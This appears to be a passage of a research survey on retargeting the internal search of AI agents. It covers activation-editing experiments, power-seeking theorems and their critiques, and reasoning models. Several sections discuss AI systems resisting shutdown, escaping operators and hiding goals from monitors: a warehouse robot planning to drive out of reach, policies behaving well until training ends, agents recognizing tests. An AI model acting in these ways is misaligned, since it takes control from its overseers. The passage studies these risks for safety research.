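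How much each kind of heuristic contributes has to be measured, and may differ between trained networks. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training doesn't select for internal search, became much more inclined to expect something like A* after reading Wentworth's follow-up. But Vendrov thought the strongest reason to expect it, the reuse of one search on many subproblems, applies only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. Most language models are not recurrent, although the Sokoban network is. Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world often face new situations, where memorized responses fail and a general method has an advantage.

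Another commenter suggested that if people could retarget all the relevant AI systems, those systems would pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The person who raised the Stockfish objection replied that the difference in efficiency could be as large as the gap between two generations of machine learning methods, which would matter even under moderate competition.

### Redirecting only the outermost search

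Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they had imagined different systems. Shah had imagined a network that is one large search with a single permanent goal, so training would fill it with heuristics for that goal. Wentworth had imagined a search subroutine that the rest of the system calls with many different goals. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, the subroutine may call itself to plan the drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Because it constantly has to accept new goals, training would keep it retargetable.

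Shah objected that another part of such a system decides what to search for, and that people need to align that part. Shah asked why training would not already have replaced it with a fixed concept of reward, if people could replace it with a fixed concept of what the user wants without crippling the system.

Wentworth replied that people should redirect only the outermost call, which starts the whole process. In the driving example, they would change the final destination from Seattle to Denver and let the search choose the intermediate stops. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly be built this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But Shah expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

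Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether someone with complete access to a human brain could retarget it. Wentworth thought so, because people can take on almost any task. He cited a colleague who, over two years, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set a website's moderation policies and shipped books abroad by Christmas. He granted that most people act mainly from habit, and that a person permanently retargeted to one goal would be very unlike a normal human. Shah expected retargeting to fail on people for a similar reason, that they rely so heavily on what they have already learned.

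A commenter on *The Plan* argued that this evidence applies only to short periods. People can decide to spend ten minutes on a math problem that has no place in their lives. But if someone edited the brain of a person living alone on an island so that the person worked on one hard number theory problem for fifty years, the person would eventually ask why they were doing it. An edit that removed the question would probably damage the open-ended curiosity needed to solve the problem. The commenter thinks a person's values are spread through the whole mind, in habits, principles and ways of settling conflicts, so no small edit could replace them.

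Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine what they would plan if they had different goals, and that the imagined plans are not much worse than their real ones. An edit that started this kind of thinking and kept it going would already redirect a lot of planning ability. After a few hours of thought, the critic was somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but had not found an edit that seemed likely to work for decades. The objection matters for Wentworth's plan because a useful AI system may have to keep its new goal for a long time while it keeps learning.

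### Choosing a target that is safe to aim at

Wentworth expects that specifying the target will take some work even with good tools. People would probably have to express it in the network's own concepts instead of choosing a ready-made one. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" or imitation of humans would be easier to express than "human values". People would also need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed system became capable. One critic warned that a deceptive system might otherwise learn to hide its goals from the tools.

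Another critic doubted that human values are natural concepts like the energy of a gas. The properties of a gas don't depend on who studies it, but love and humor may depend on how human minds work. An AI with a different kind of mind might have no matching concept, or one that agrees with the human concept in familiar cases but diverges from it as the AI learns more.

A nearly right target can be disastrous if the search is powerful enough. Wentworth did not consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence and wanted a target that fails gracefully, such as one that leaves the system willing to accept correction. In *The Plan* at the end of 2025, Wentworth still proposed looking for a good target among an AI's concepts and retargeting the search to it, and still saw understanding natural abstraction as the main obstacle.

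### Byrnes's version for agents with a built-in planner

Steven Byrnes pointed out that the idea also applies if programmers build the search themselves instead of relying on training to produce it. They do this in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent uses a world model and a value function that rates the world model's predictions. People would then look for concepts in the world model and set the value of each one by hand, high for what the agent should seek and low for what it should avoid.

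*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) applies this to future systems that learn as the human brain does. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most tasks.) According to *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, a 2023 essay that recommends the plan, developers get the agent to think of something, which activates a pattern in the part that learns about the world. They then set the connections from that pattern to the part that evaluates plans. Byrnes's example of a concept to reward is human flourishing.

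One worry is that the agent would edit itself to believe falsely that people are flourishing. Byrnes answers, much as Turner did for the diamond-valuing agent, that the agent would judge this plan by its present values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't protect it from a villain by learning to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon.

A commenter objected that people do mistake shallow substitutes for what they value. Some bodybuilders inject oil that makes their arms look muscular, and some people who value harmony merely avoid conflict, which makes the quarrel harder to solve. An agent whose concept is already shallow will judge the shallow substitute good by its present values and resist correction. This is a problem for the second step of Byrnes's plan, because the pattern that developers find may represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'" rather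 than flourishing itself.

Byrnes listed other open problems in a comment on Wentworth's proposal. Developers must decide which concepts the agent should value and how much, and keep it safe until it has learned them. An inventive planner will also create situations unlike any the agent has met, and developers must foresee how a concept will apply in them. Byrnes said he had no strong reason to believe that the plan would or would not produce a good future.

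### Editing one activation in a maze network

Experiments on small networks have tested parts of these ideas. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five-square region in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

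Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the policy would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two divide at some square. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the choice in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese." The policy was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. This fits shard theory, in which nearby cheese activates one influence on behavior and the corner another.

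About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from a different maze, and checked whether this changed the policy's most likely move at the square where the paths divide. The move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when it had the cheese in the same place.

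They then set a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5, a large positive value, at a position they chose. The policy often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner, and it sometimes ignored the edited position, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 after the edit to one activation and 0.695 after similar edits in all 11 channels. With a probability of 0.647 for each correct move, a policy would take ten steps without a mistake only about 1 percent of the time, though it could still arrive by a less direct route. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network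 must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

Another method was to record the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtract the difference while the policy ran. This made the policy much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the policy to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

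These edits are impressive because they change so little, but they fall short of Wentworth's third step. Setting the activation seems to make the network behave as if there were cheese at the chosen place, so the policy goes somewhere different but still pursues cheese. Mini and colleagues also didn't show that the network searches for a route, so the edit may have redirected a policy that doesn't plan.

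### Choosing among several targets

A follow-up experiment used Heist, a game with more than one kind of target. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network. Even in a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any target, it went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

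The same channels in the network responded to all four targets, at different levels of activation. Negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero as it collected the objects there. Adding a constant to every activation in a layer could therefore make the network act as if it had reached a later stage of the game. With 4.8 added to one layer, the agent went for the green key first 94 percent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52 percent of the time, for reasons that remain unclear. The gem was the hardest target to select, with a best result of 50 percent from a change to the first layer.

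This control is crude, because nobody could predict which constant would select which target. The researchers got more precise control by setting the activations to zero in every branch of the maze except one. The agent then always went to the remaining branch, although nothing blocked the others. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the branches with zeroed activations, whatever they contained. This edit therefore controls where the agent goes rather than which kind of object it seeks, much like the edit in the cheese maze. The experiments covered one game and mostly one saved version of one network.

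### Moving goals between versions of a Craftax agent

*Searching for Goals*, a report on a project inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes a test in Craftax, a richer, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where the agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters and no built-in world model. It had trained for 1 billion steps by reinforcement learning.

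The researchers first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which goal or intermediate goal it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but no more so than probes given only the agent's raw observations, because what the agent sees and carries usually makes the best next step obvious. The probes therefore gave no evidence of a goal in the activations beyond what was already apparent in the game. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals. The agent might still represent goals in a form that linear probes miss, but the failed edits make it less likely that it stores a goal that people can simply overwrite.

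Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained a copy of the agent for 50 million more steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to its weights. They then moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01 to 1 percent) was enough for the original agent to do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. Other transplants made it craft torches or build bridges over water.

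The author concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, but no long-term planning that can be retargeted. Transplanting weights for gathering coal may only strengthen the agent's existing coal-gathering habits. The author found separate sets of weights for different goals, and no common set that people could use to aim the agent at any goal they chose. The author suggests that this may matter less for agents built from language models, which may have learned about almost any goal from text.

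The transplant also omits the part of Wentworth's plan that was meant to solve inner alignment. To find the right weights, the researchers had to write a reward for the new goal and train on it, so the copy could have learned something other than the intended goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), another account of the project, describes the research as preliminary.

### Which systems are easiest to retarget

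Retargeting is simplest when a system has an explicit planner and a separate objective. The warehouse robot that would have hit the forklift needs only a collision penalty added to its objective, with no change to its planner or world model. The planners in the Wall tests take their goal as an image, so a user can redirect them by supplying a different one. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post*, on a 2024 project that looked for the goal inside a toy agent, separates two difficulties of retargeting a trained agent, which are knowing which goal to give it and finding out how it encodes that goal. An explicit planner with a separate objective removes the second difficulty.

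The second difficulty has been severe in the trained networks. Edits to the maze and Heist networks changed where the agents went, and the Craftax transplants strengthened particular habits. The Sokoban network does plan, but experiments have changed only its routes, not its aim. *Searching for Search* (2022) adds that researchers don't have a clear idea of what a search process would look like inside a network, which makes one hard to find.

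The proposal therefore works best on the kind of system that is most dangerous under the classical argument, a planner that compares many plans and picks the highest-scoring one. This counts in favor of such planners, since people can read and replace their objectives. But wide search makes a mistake in the new target more harmful, because it is more likely to find a plan that matches the target concept without being what people intended.

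Wentworth suggests that systems without retargetable search may not be very dangerous, but this is only partly reassuring. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal skillfully without any sign of search, and a more capable policy could do the same with worse results. Because such a policy has no objective to replace, developers would have to correct it by changing its training.

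## Separate goals and world models, and the pursuit of power

Although people can replace an explicit planner's objective, some AI safety researchers predict that such a planner would resist shutdown and gather resources under almost any objective. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general idea, instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, because these help with a wide range of goals.

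### Counting the goals that favor shutdown

The argument applies even if the agent doesn't value power for its own sake. A planner ranks the outcomes it can reach, and shutdown usually leads to only one outcome, while staying on leaves many available. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, and going right is best under four of them.

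| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Only two of the six goals favor death. In general, $n$ outcomes can stand in $n!$ orders of preference, and $(n-1)!$ of these put shutdown first. The share that favors shutdown is

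$$\frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

A planner that can reach 99 outcomes besides shutdown would accept shutdown under 1 in 100 of the possible rankings of those outcomes. This matters for a planner whose objective can be swapped, because the same planner would faithfully carry out any of these goals.

The result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If the cherry and the apple count as one outcome, "fruit", half of the orderings favor death. The count also gives every ordering equal weight, although designers don't choose goals at random.

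### The theorems and their conditions

Before working on shard theory, Alex Turner led the first attempt to prove a general version. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

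Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some range of goals, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward any policy could expect to collect from $s$. The formula leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front scales the result to one step's reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end, such as shutdown, receives the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in takes the better one, so its power is 2/3.

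The main result concerns policies that maximize average reward over unlimited time. Reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. If an agent could stay forever in more than one state, then for each such state, at least as many of these functions favor ending up elsewhere as favor staying there. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so an agent that prefers to end up elsewhere must never enter it.

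The theorem applies to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is not the best way to achieve most goals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

No real system follows a perfect policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced that condition with retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and chooses an outcome. Suppose each setting that leads to death has $n$ rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

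Many procedures meet this condition, including one that picks an outcome at random and a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution over plans, but a procedure that always takes the same action does not. The condition can also hold for training, which turns a reward function into a policy. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to find the way out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items would not make its policies leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can probably produce policies that leave the room or stay, depending on the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods and planners become more retargetable as they improve.

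The prediction of power-seeking depends heavily on what an agent's settings control. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five first moves. If the settings assign rewards to moves, at least four times as many settings favor another move as favor the ladder, and the player dies. If they assign rewards to later outcomes, most favor the ladder. The prediction therefore applies much better to a planner, which compares outcomes, than to a policy made of habits about which action to take.

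Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added the effect of training. They consider every goal that would have produced the agent's behavior in training. In CoinRun, these include reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Training restricts the rewards of states the agent visited, but new states can have any reward. If a goal favors shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a state the agent can keep returning to gives a goal that favors staying on and fits training equally well. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals avoid shutdown.

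A state counts toward $n$ only if the agent cares enough about the future. The discounted number of visits to it must be more than 1, since the agent can visit the shutdown state only once. If the agent arrives at step $k$ and stays, this condition is

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,k-1}}{1-\gamma} > 1$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, only states one step away qualify. The limit rises to 22 steps at 0.9 and 459 steps at 0.99, so a short-sighted agent has fewer reasons to stay on.

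Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent has learned a goal, and that training picked this goal at random from all the goals consistent with its training. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. The shutdown state must also be new, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that experienced shutdown during training.

### Why the count may predict little

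The weakest assumption is that the goal is picked at random. One critic described a game with a million steps, in which an agent can stop at any step and each possible goal rewards stopping at exactly one of them. At step 436, one goal requires stopping and 999,564 require going on. Developers who wanted an agent that stops at step 436 could still train one easily.

Turner (2024) now makes a similar criticism in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), rejecting the argument that training will probably produce scheming AI because more goals lead to scheming than don't. Turner jokes about being "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" after writing two papers on them. Turner's main example is a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. Each of the other 99,999,008 problems has 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that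 fits the training data gives wrong answers elsewhere. Networks trained this way still learn to solve new problems, because training favors some functions far more than others.

Hubinger answered that a valid counting argument would count a network's parameter settings, not functions. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count them this way. Their exchange was about scheming, but the same problem affects Krakovna and Kramar's count. The CoinRun agent did not choose at random between the coin and the end of the level, and Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences from how the agents were trained.

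Turner has also warned, in line with shard theory, that the 2019 paper can lead readers to mistake reward for the agent's goal. If the two differ, the theorems apply to the goals an agent ends up with, so a developer cannot conclude from them that most reward functions used in training produce agents that seek power.

Philosophers have asked whether the theorems concern the right kind of power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to them, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorems fail to establish the version of instrumental convergence that the case for catastrophe depends on. Pac-Man keeps more options open by avoiding a ghost, but this is very different from overpowering humanity. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know when power-seeking policies disempower others.

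*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power serves most goals, but argues that the claim may not predict much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, someone choosing between a large fortune and high political office could reasonably go either way. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

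Besides the counting argument, there is an argument from incentives. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so systems that plan strategically toward bad objectives will have an incentive to seek it. It also grants that developers who actively try may find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power, and that human evolution involved no such effort.

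*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen the wrong goals. A policy with far-reaching goals of its own would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior. The high reward it earned would reinforce the goals behind that good behavior, and the policy would seek power more directly once it noticed that training had ended. This gives a reason other than chance for such goals to persist, but it assumes the policy already has them.

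### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a view that would make the choice between planners and policies much less important. In written conversations in 2021 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from powerful plans, whatever process finds them. Rohin Shah summarized the argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), and it runs roughly as follows:

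1. People will use AI for tasks that change the world, and such tasks need plans that anticipate consequences and find ways around obstacles.
2. Developers keep selecting systems that do more impressive things, which eventually selects for a general ability to make such plans.
3. This selection doesn't determine what the plans aim at.
4. Survival and resources help with most aims, so most powerful plans include getting them.

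Yudkowsky compared people who hope for a safe design to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who think the laws of thermodynamics won't apply to their engine. He also argued that dangerous abilities come along with useful ones. A system that learns to drive red cars well will be very close to being able to drive blue cars, even if it never drives one in training. In the same way, a system that can solve the hardest scientific problems would be close to being able to take power.

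On this view, a system that only writes plans is hardly safer than one that carries them out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* describes someone asking an honest question-answering system for a plan to cure cancer. Human values take a lot of information to specify, whereas the pursuit of an outcome by any effective means takes little, so most possible plans gain resources in ways that are bad for people. The difficulty lies in choosing a plan, which the system has already done when it answers.

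Ngo replied that humans evolved in conditions that rewarded seeking power, and that a system trained on mathematics or science would not have that history. Such a system might become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining poor at pursuing goals over months. Chess is another counterexample. People find it very hard, but programmers can easily specify a search for good moves that never affects anything outside the game.

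Yudkowsky granted that a theorem prover might work by memorizing many shallow patterns and would be less dangerous, but he doubted that proofs alone could protect the world from other AI systems.

Shah agreed that powerful plans require this kind of reasoning, but argued that it is dangerous only when it serves a bad goal, and that developers might get the goal right without extraordinary effort. Shah also thought that separating planning from acting would help up to a point, because a plan that people carry out can lead to disaster only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. Making such a plan takes a more intelligent system than causing a disaster by acting directly.

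The argument about plans has the same weakness as the argument about goals, because no system draws its plans at random from all those that would work. A model trained on medical research will propose drug trials long before it proposes taking over hospitals. A planner that searches millions of options without a learned tendency toward familiar plans may well reach the takeover. The method of finding plans therefore matters as long as familiar kinds of plans are good enough for the task. If they aren't, a system can succeed only by going beyond them, and Yudkowsky's case becomes much stronger. He objected to proposals for weaker systems on the grounds that a system can be perfectly safe and still useless, as a rock is.

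### What a separate goal changes

A separable architecture keeps the world model, the objective and the planner in distinct parts. The same system will pursue whatever outcome its objective favors, which makes it easy to correct but is also the property that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on power-seeking requires.

When an AI's objective is separate from its world model, people can read the objective without seeing everything it implies. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each crate, delivers one crate a minute and loses a point for each minute of extra driving. A worker comes to switch it off, and the robot can drive out of reach in two minutes. If it plans an hour ahead, escaping loses 2 points and leaves 58 minutes for deliveries, so the planner expects 578 points from escaping and none from shutdown, even though the objective doesn't mention the switch. To find this behavior,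 designers would have to work out what the planner does with the objective or test it in a simulator.

Designers can also limit how far ahead the robot plans. If it plans only one minute ahead, driving away loses it a point and gains it nothing, so it lets the worker switch it off. A short horizon is the practical counterpart of a low discount factor in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. It also makes a planner less capable. Alrasheed and colleagues found that short-sighted planners failed to reach distant targets.

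Replacing the objective works only if the system permits it. A planner that understands what its operators intend will predict that a new objective would lead to fewer crates, so it has the same reason to prevent the replacement as to prevent shutdown. To allow it, the robot in the example would need either a short planning horizon or an objective that favors accepting changes.

Anyone else who gains access to the system can also replace its objective. The world model is usually the expensive part, and its predictions don't depend on what they are used for. DreamerV4 learned its world model of Minecraft before its developers added any reward, and they could have added a different one. Improving the world model helps a planner pursue a malicious objective as much as a good one.

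A policy without a separate objective offers less protection than it might seem to. In the Craftax experiments, the agent gained new skills when a small share of weights was moved into it from a retrained copy. Turner's 2024 memo lists deliberate uses of this kind among the main worries, including people who build agents out of AI models and give them large-scale projects, and governments that misuse AI.

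A separate objective is a considerable advantage when one careful developer controls the system, because the developer can inspect, test and change that objective. The advantage shrinks as more people obtain copies of the system.

### A ban on capable long-term planning agents

One response is not to build the most capable planners. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report on them. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

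Cohen and colleagues argue that a long-term planner has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this. A capable agent may recognize a test and behave well until it ends. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape would itself be dangerous. The incentive also applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the agent searches when it acts.

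Turner's memo takes nearly the opposite position on testing. Turner sees little evidence that models will scheme unless someone gives them a large-scale task, and would let experiments guide policy. The memo supports rules that require decisive countermeasures once anyone observes an AI seeking power on its own. Such rules work only if the behavior shows up before it causes serious harm, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that it will.

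A ban also needs a way to identify the agents it covers. If tests can't show which agents are too capable, regulators need another criterion, such as the amount of computation used in training. *Position* (2025) objects that limits based on training computation miss abilities that come from computation while a system is running. It proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, judged by the sequences of actions they take on their own. Regulators could observe this in systems already in use, whereas Cohen and colleagues want to stop dangerous agents before anyone builds them.

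### A world model without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would keep the world model and leave out the objective and the planner. One part generates theories that explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their conclusions so that the system can report uncertainty instead of guessing confidently. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

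Researchers could use a Scientist AI to speed up their work. It could also serve as a guardrail for other agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

The design partly addresses the worry about systems that write plans. A system that only estimates probabilities doesn't choose a plan, so people can propose their own plans and ask about the side effects of each. They still have to think of the right questions. If they ask the system for a plan, it has to search for one, and the problem of the cancer cure returns.

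The missing parts are also easy to rebuild. A programmer can write a short loop that lists 1,000 plans, asks the Scientist AI for the probability that each one achieves some goal, and carries out the plan with the highest probability. The result is a planner with an excellent world model, so a Scientist AI would need controls on who can use it and for what.

A world model used as a guardrail would have to check actions chosen by agents that search. In Khattar and colleagues' robot tests, a rule that blocked movements predicted to be unsafe let more unsafe movements through when the robot considered more candidate movements. A guardrail that also blocks actions whose effects it is unsure about would catch more of these, but would also block many harmless actions.

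In 2021, Ngo suggested building AI that does science without acting in the world. Yudkowsky replied that scientists have to decide which experiments to run. A good experiment is one whose predicted results would distinguish between theories, so finding one is a search over actions with a world model. Yudkowsky accepted that a system which only explains data collected by others would be less dangerous, but doubted that it could do enough. If people choose the experiments themselves, the AI doesn't have to do this planning, but research is slower.

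## What kind of optimization long reasoning is

The strongest language models are now reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A learned policy produces each token, but over a whole chain the model can try an approach to a problem, reject it and try another, so these models fit neither side of the contrast between planners and learned policies. Whether the classical worries about search apply to them depends on how developers train and run them.

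### Training on results

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed recipe. The company started from a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and logic. Each training step had four parts:

1. Sample: the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An answer is a chain of thought followed by a final result.
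2. Reward: a fixed rule checks the result, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running a program on test cases. It also checks the format, but not whether the reasoning is sound.
3. Compare: the algorithm works out how each answer did relative to the other 15.
4. Update: the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

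With $r_i$ as the reward of answer $i$, the comparison is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training applies this score to the whole answer, so a bad step in a chain that reached a right answer also becomes more likely.

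The first model that DeepSeek trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high school mathematics exam. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. Nobody had taught the model to reconsider its work, although its original training text contained a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek trained R1, the version it released for general use, in further stages, partly on selected examples of readable reasoning.

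A trained model normally answers a question with a single chain of reasoning, but developers can also draw several chains and choose among them. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, reports results for both methods on the same exam. The model solved 74 percent of the problems with one answer each, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. The last method, best-of-n, is an explicit search carried out outside the model.

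### The dispute over o1

OpenAI did not publish its training recipe for o1, and many people believed that the model ran a search every time it answered. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the institute AI2, argued in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, on the blog Interconnects, that o1 generated several candidates for each step of its reasoning, rated them and continued from a good one. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of the computing power spent on an answer, which suggested that the company could control how widely the model searched. The price also seemed too high for a model that was probably no bigger than its predecessor. And o1 backtracked from its mistakes, whereas earlier language models tended to persist in theirs.

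Within months, Lambert rejected this view. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that all of the search happens in training, as reinforcement learning explores different chains of reasoning and reinforces the ones that succeed. OpenAI could have produced its chart by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and scoring each group. Lambert's team had seen a model write phrases like "wait, let me check that" after long training that rewarded only results. Lambert also doubted that a program could reliably split language into steps to check and branch from, as it can split a board game into moves.

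OpenAI researcher Hunter Lightman described o1 similarly in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said he had not expected to see a model that only predicts the next token turn back from a wrong path. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search.

The idea of an explicit search came back with OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who speculated that o3 searched over possible chains of thought with the help of an evaluator, somewhat as AlphaZero searches over moves. DeepSeek then showed that training on results can produce backtracking without explicit search. This doesn't prove that o1 or o3 worked the same way, but it makes Lambert's second explanation the more likely one for o1.

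### A problem with three answers

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied the chains that R1 writes. One problem asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. Two seatings count as the same if one is a rotation of the other. Marjanović and colleagues divide the model's chain into numbered cycles, and these are some of its attempts:

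- At first, the model treats the three friends as one block. The block and the other five people can sit in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives 720.
- In cycle 2, it fixes Pierre's seat and puts Rosa and Thomas on either side, which gives 2 × 5! = 240. It notices the conflict and asks which answer is correct.
- In cycle 13, it returns to fixing seats and gets 240 again.
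- In cycle 18, it starts on a new formula and drops it almost at once.
- In cycle 20, it fixes Pierre's seat once more, counts the two ways of placing Rosa and Thomas twice, and gets 480.

The correct answer is 720. The second method leaves out the seatings where Pierre is at either end of the group, and including them gives 3 × 240 = 720. A smaller case would have exposed the error. With only four people at the table, the three friends always sit together, so the answer must be 3! = 6. The block method gives 6, while the methods from cycles 2 and 20 give 2 and 4.

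Marjanović and colleagues analyzed 400 of R1's reasoning chains on mathematics, confusing sentences, misleading context and harmful requests. In a typical chain, the model restates the problem, reaches a first answer, reconsiders it one or more times and then commits to a final answer. The first attempt is usually the longest. In some later cycles the model tries a new approach, but in many it repeats a check it has already made, especially on harder mathematics problems. When asked to add two bolts of blue fiber to half as much white fiber, the model found the right answer, 3, and then checked the same reading of the question several times.

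R1's developers filtered and corrected some of its training examples, so these habits may partly reflect those choices. Reasoning patterns also vary between models. Alibaba's Qwen3 resembles R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss reasons very differently.

### Which parts of a planner are there

In the seating chain, the candidates are methods of counting, and the model tests them by comparing the answers they give. In a task that involves acting in the world, the candidates could be plans, and the model can write down what it expects each plan to lead to. These predictions serve as a world model.

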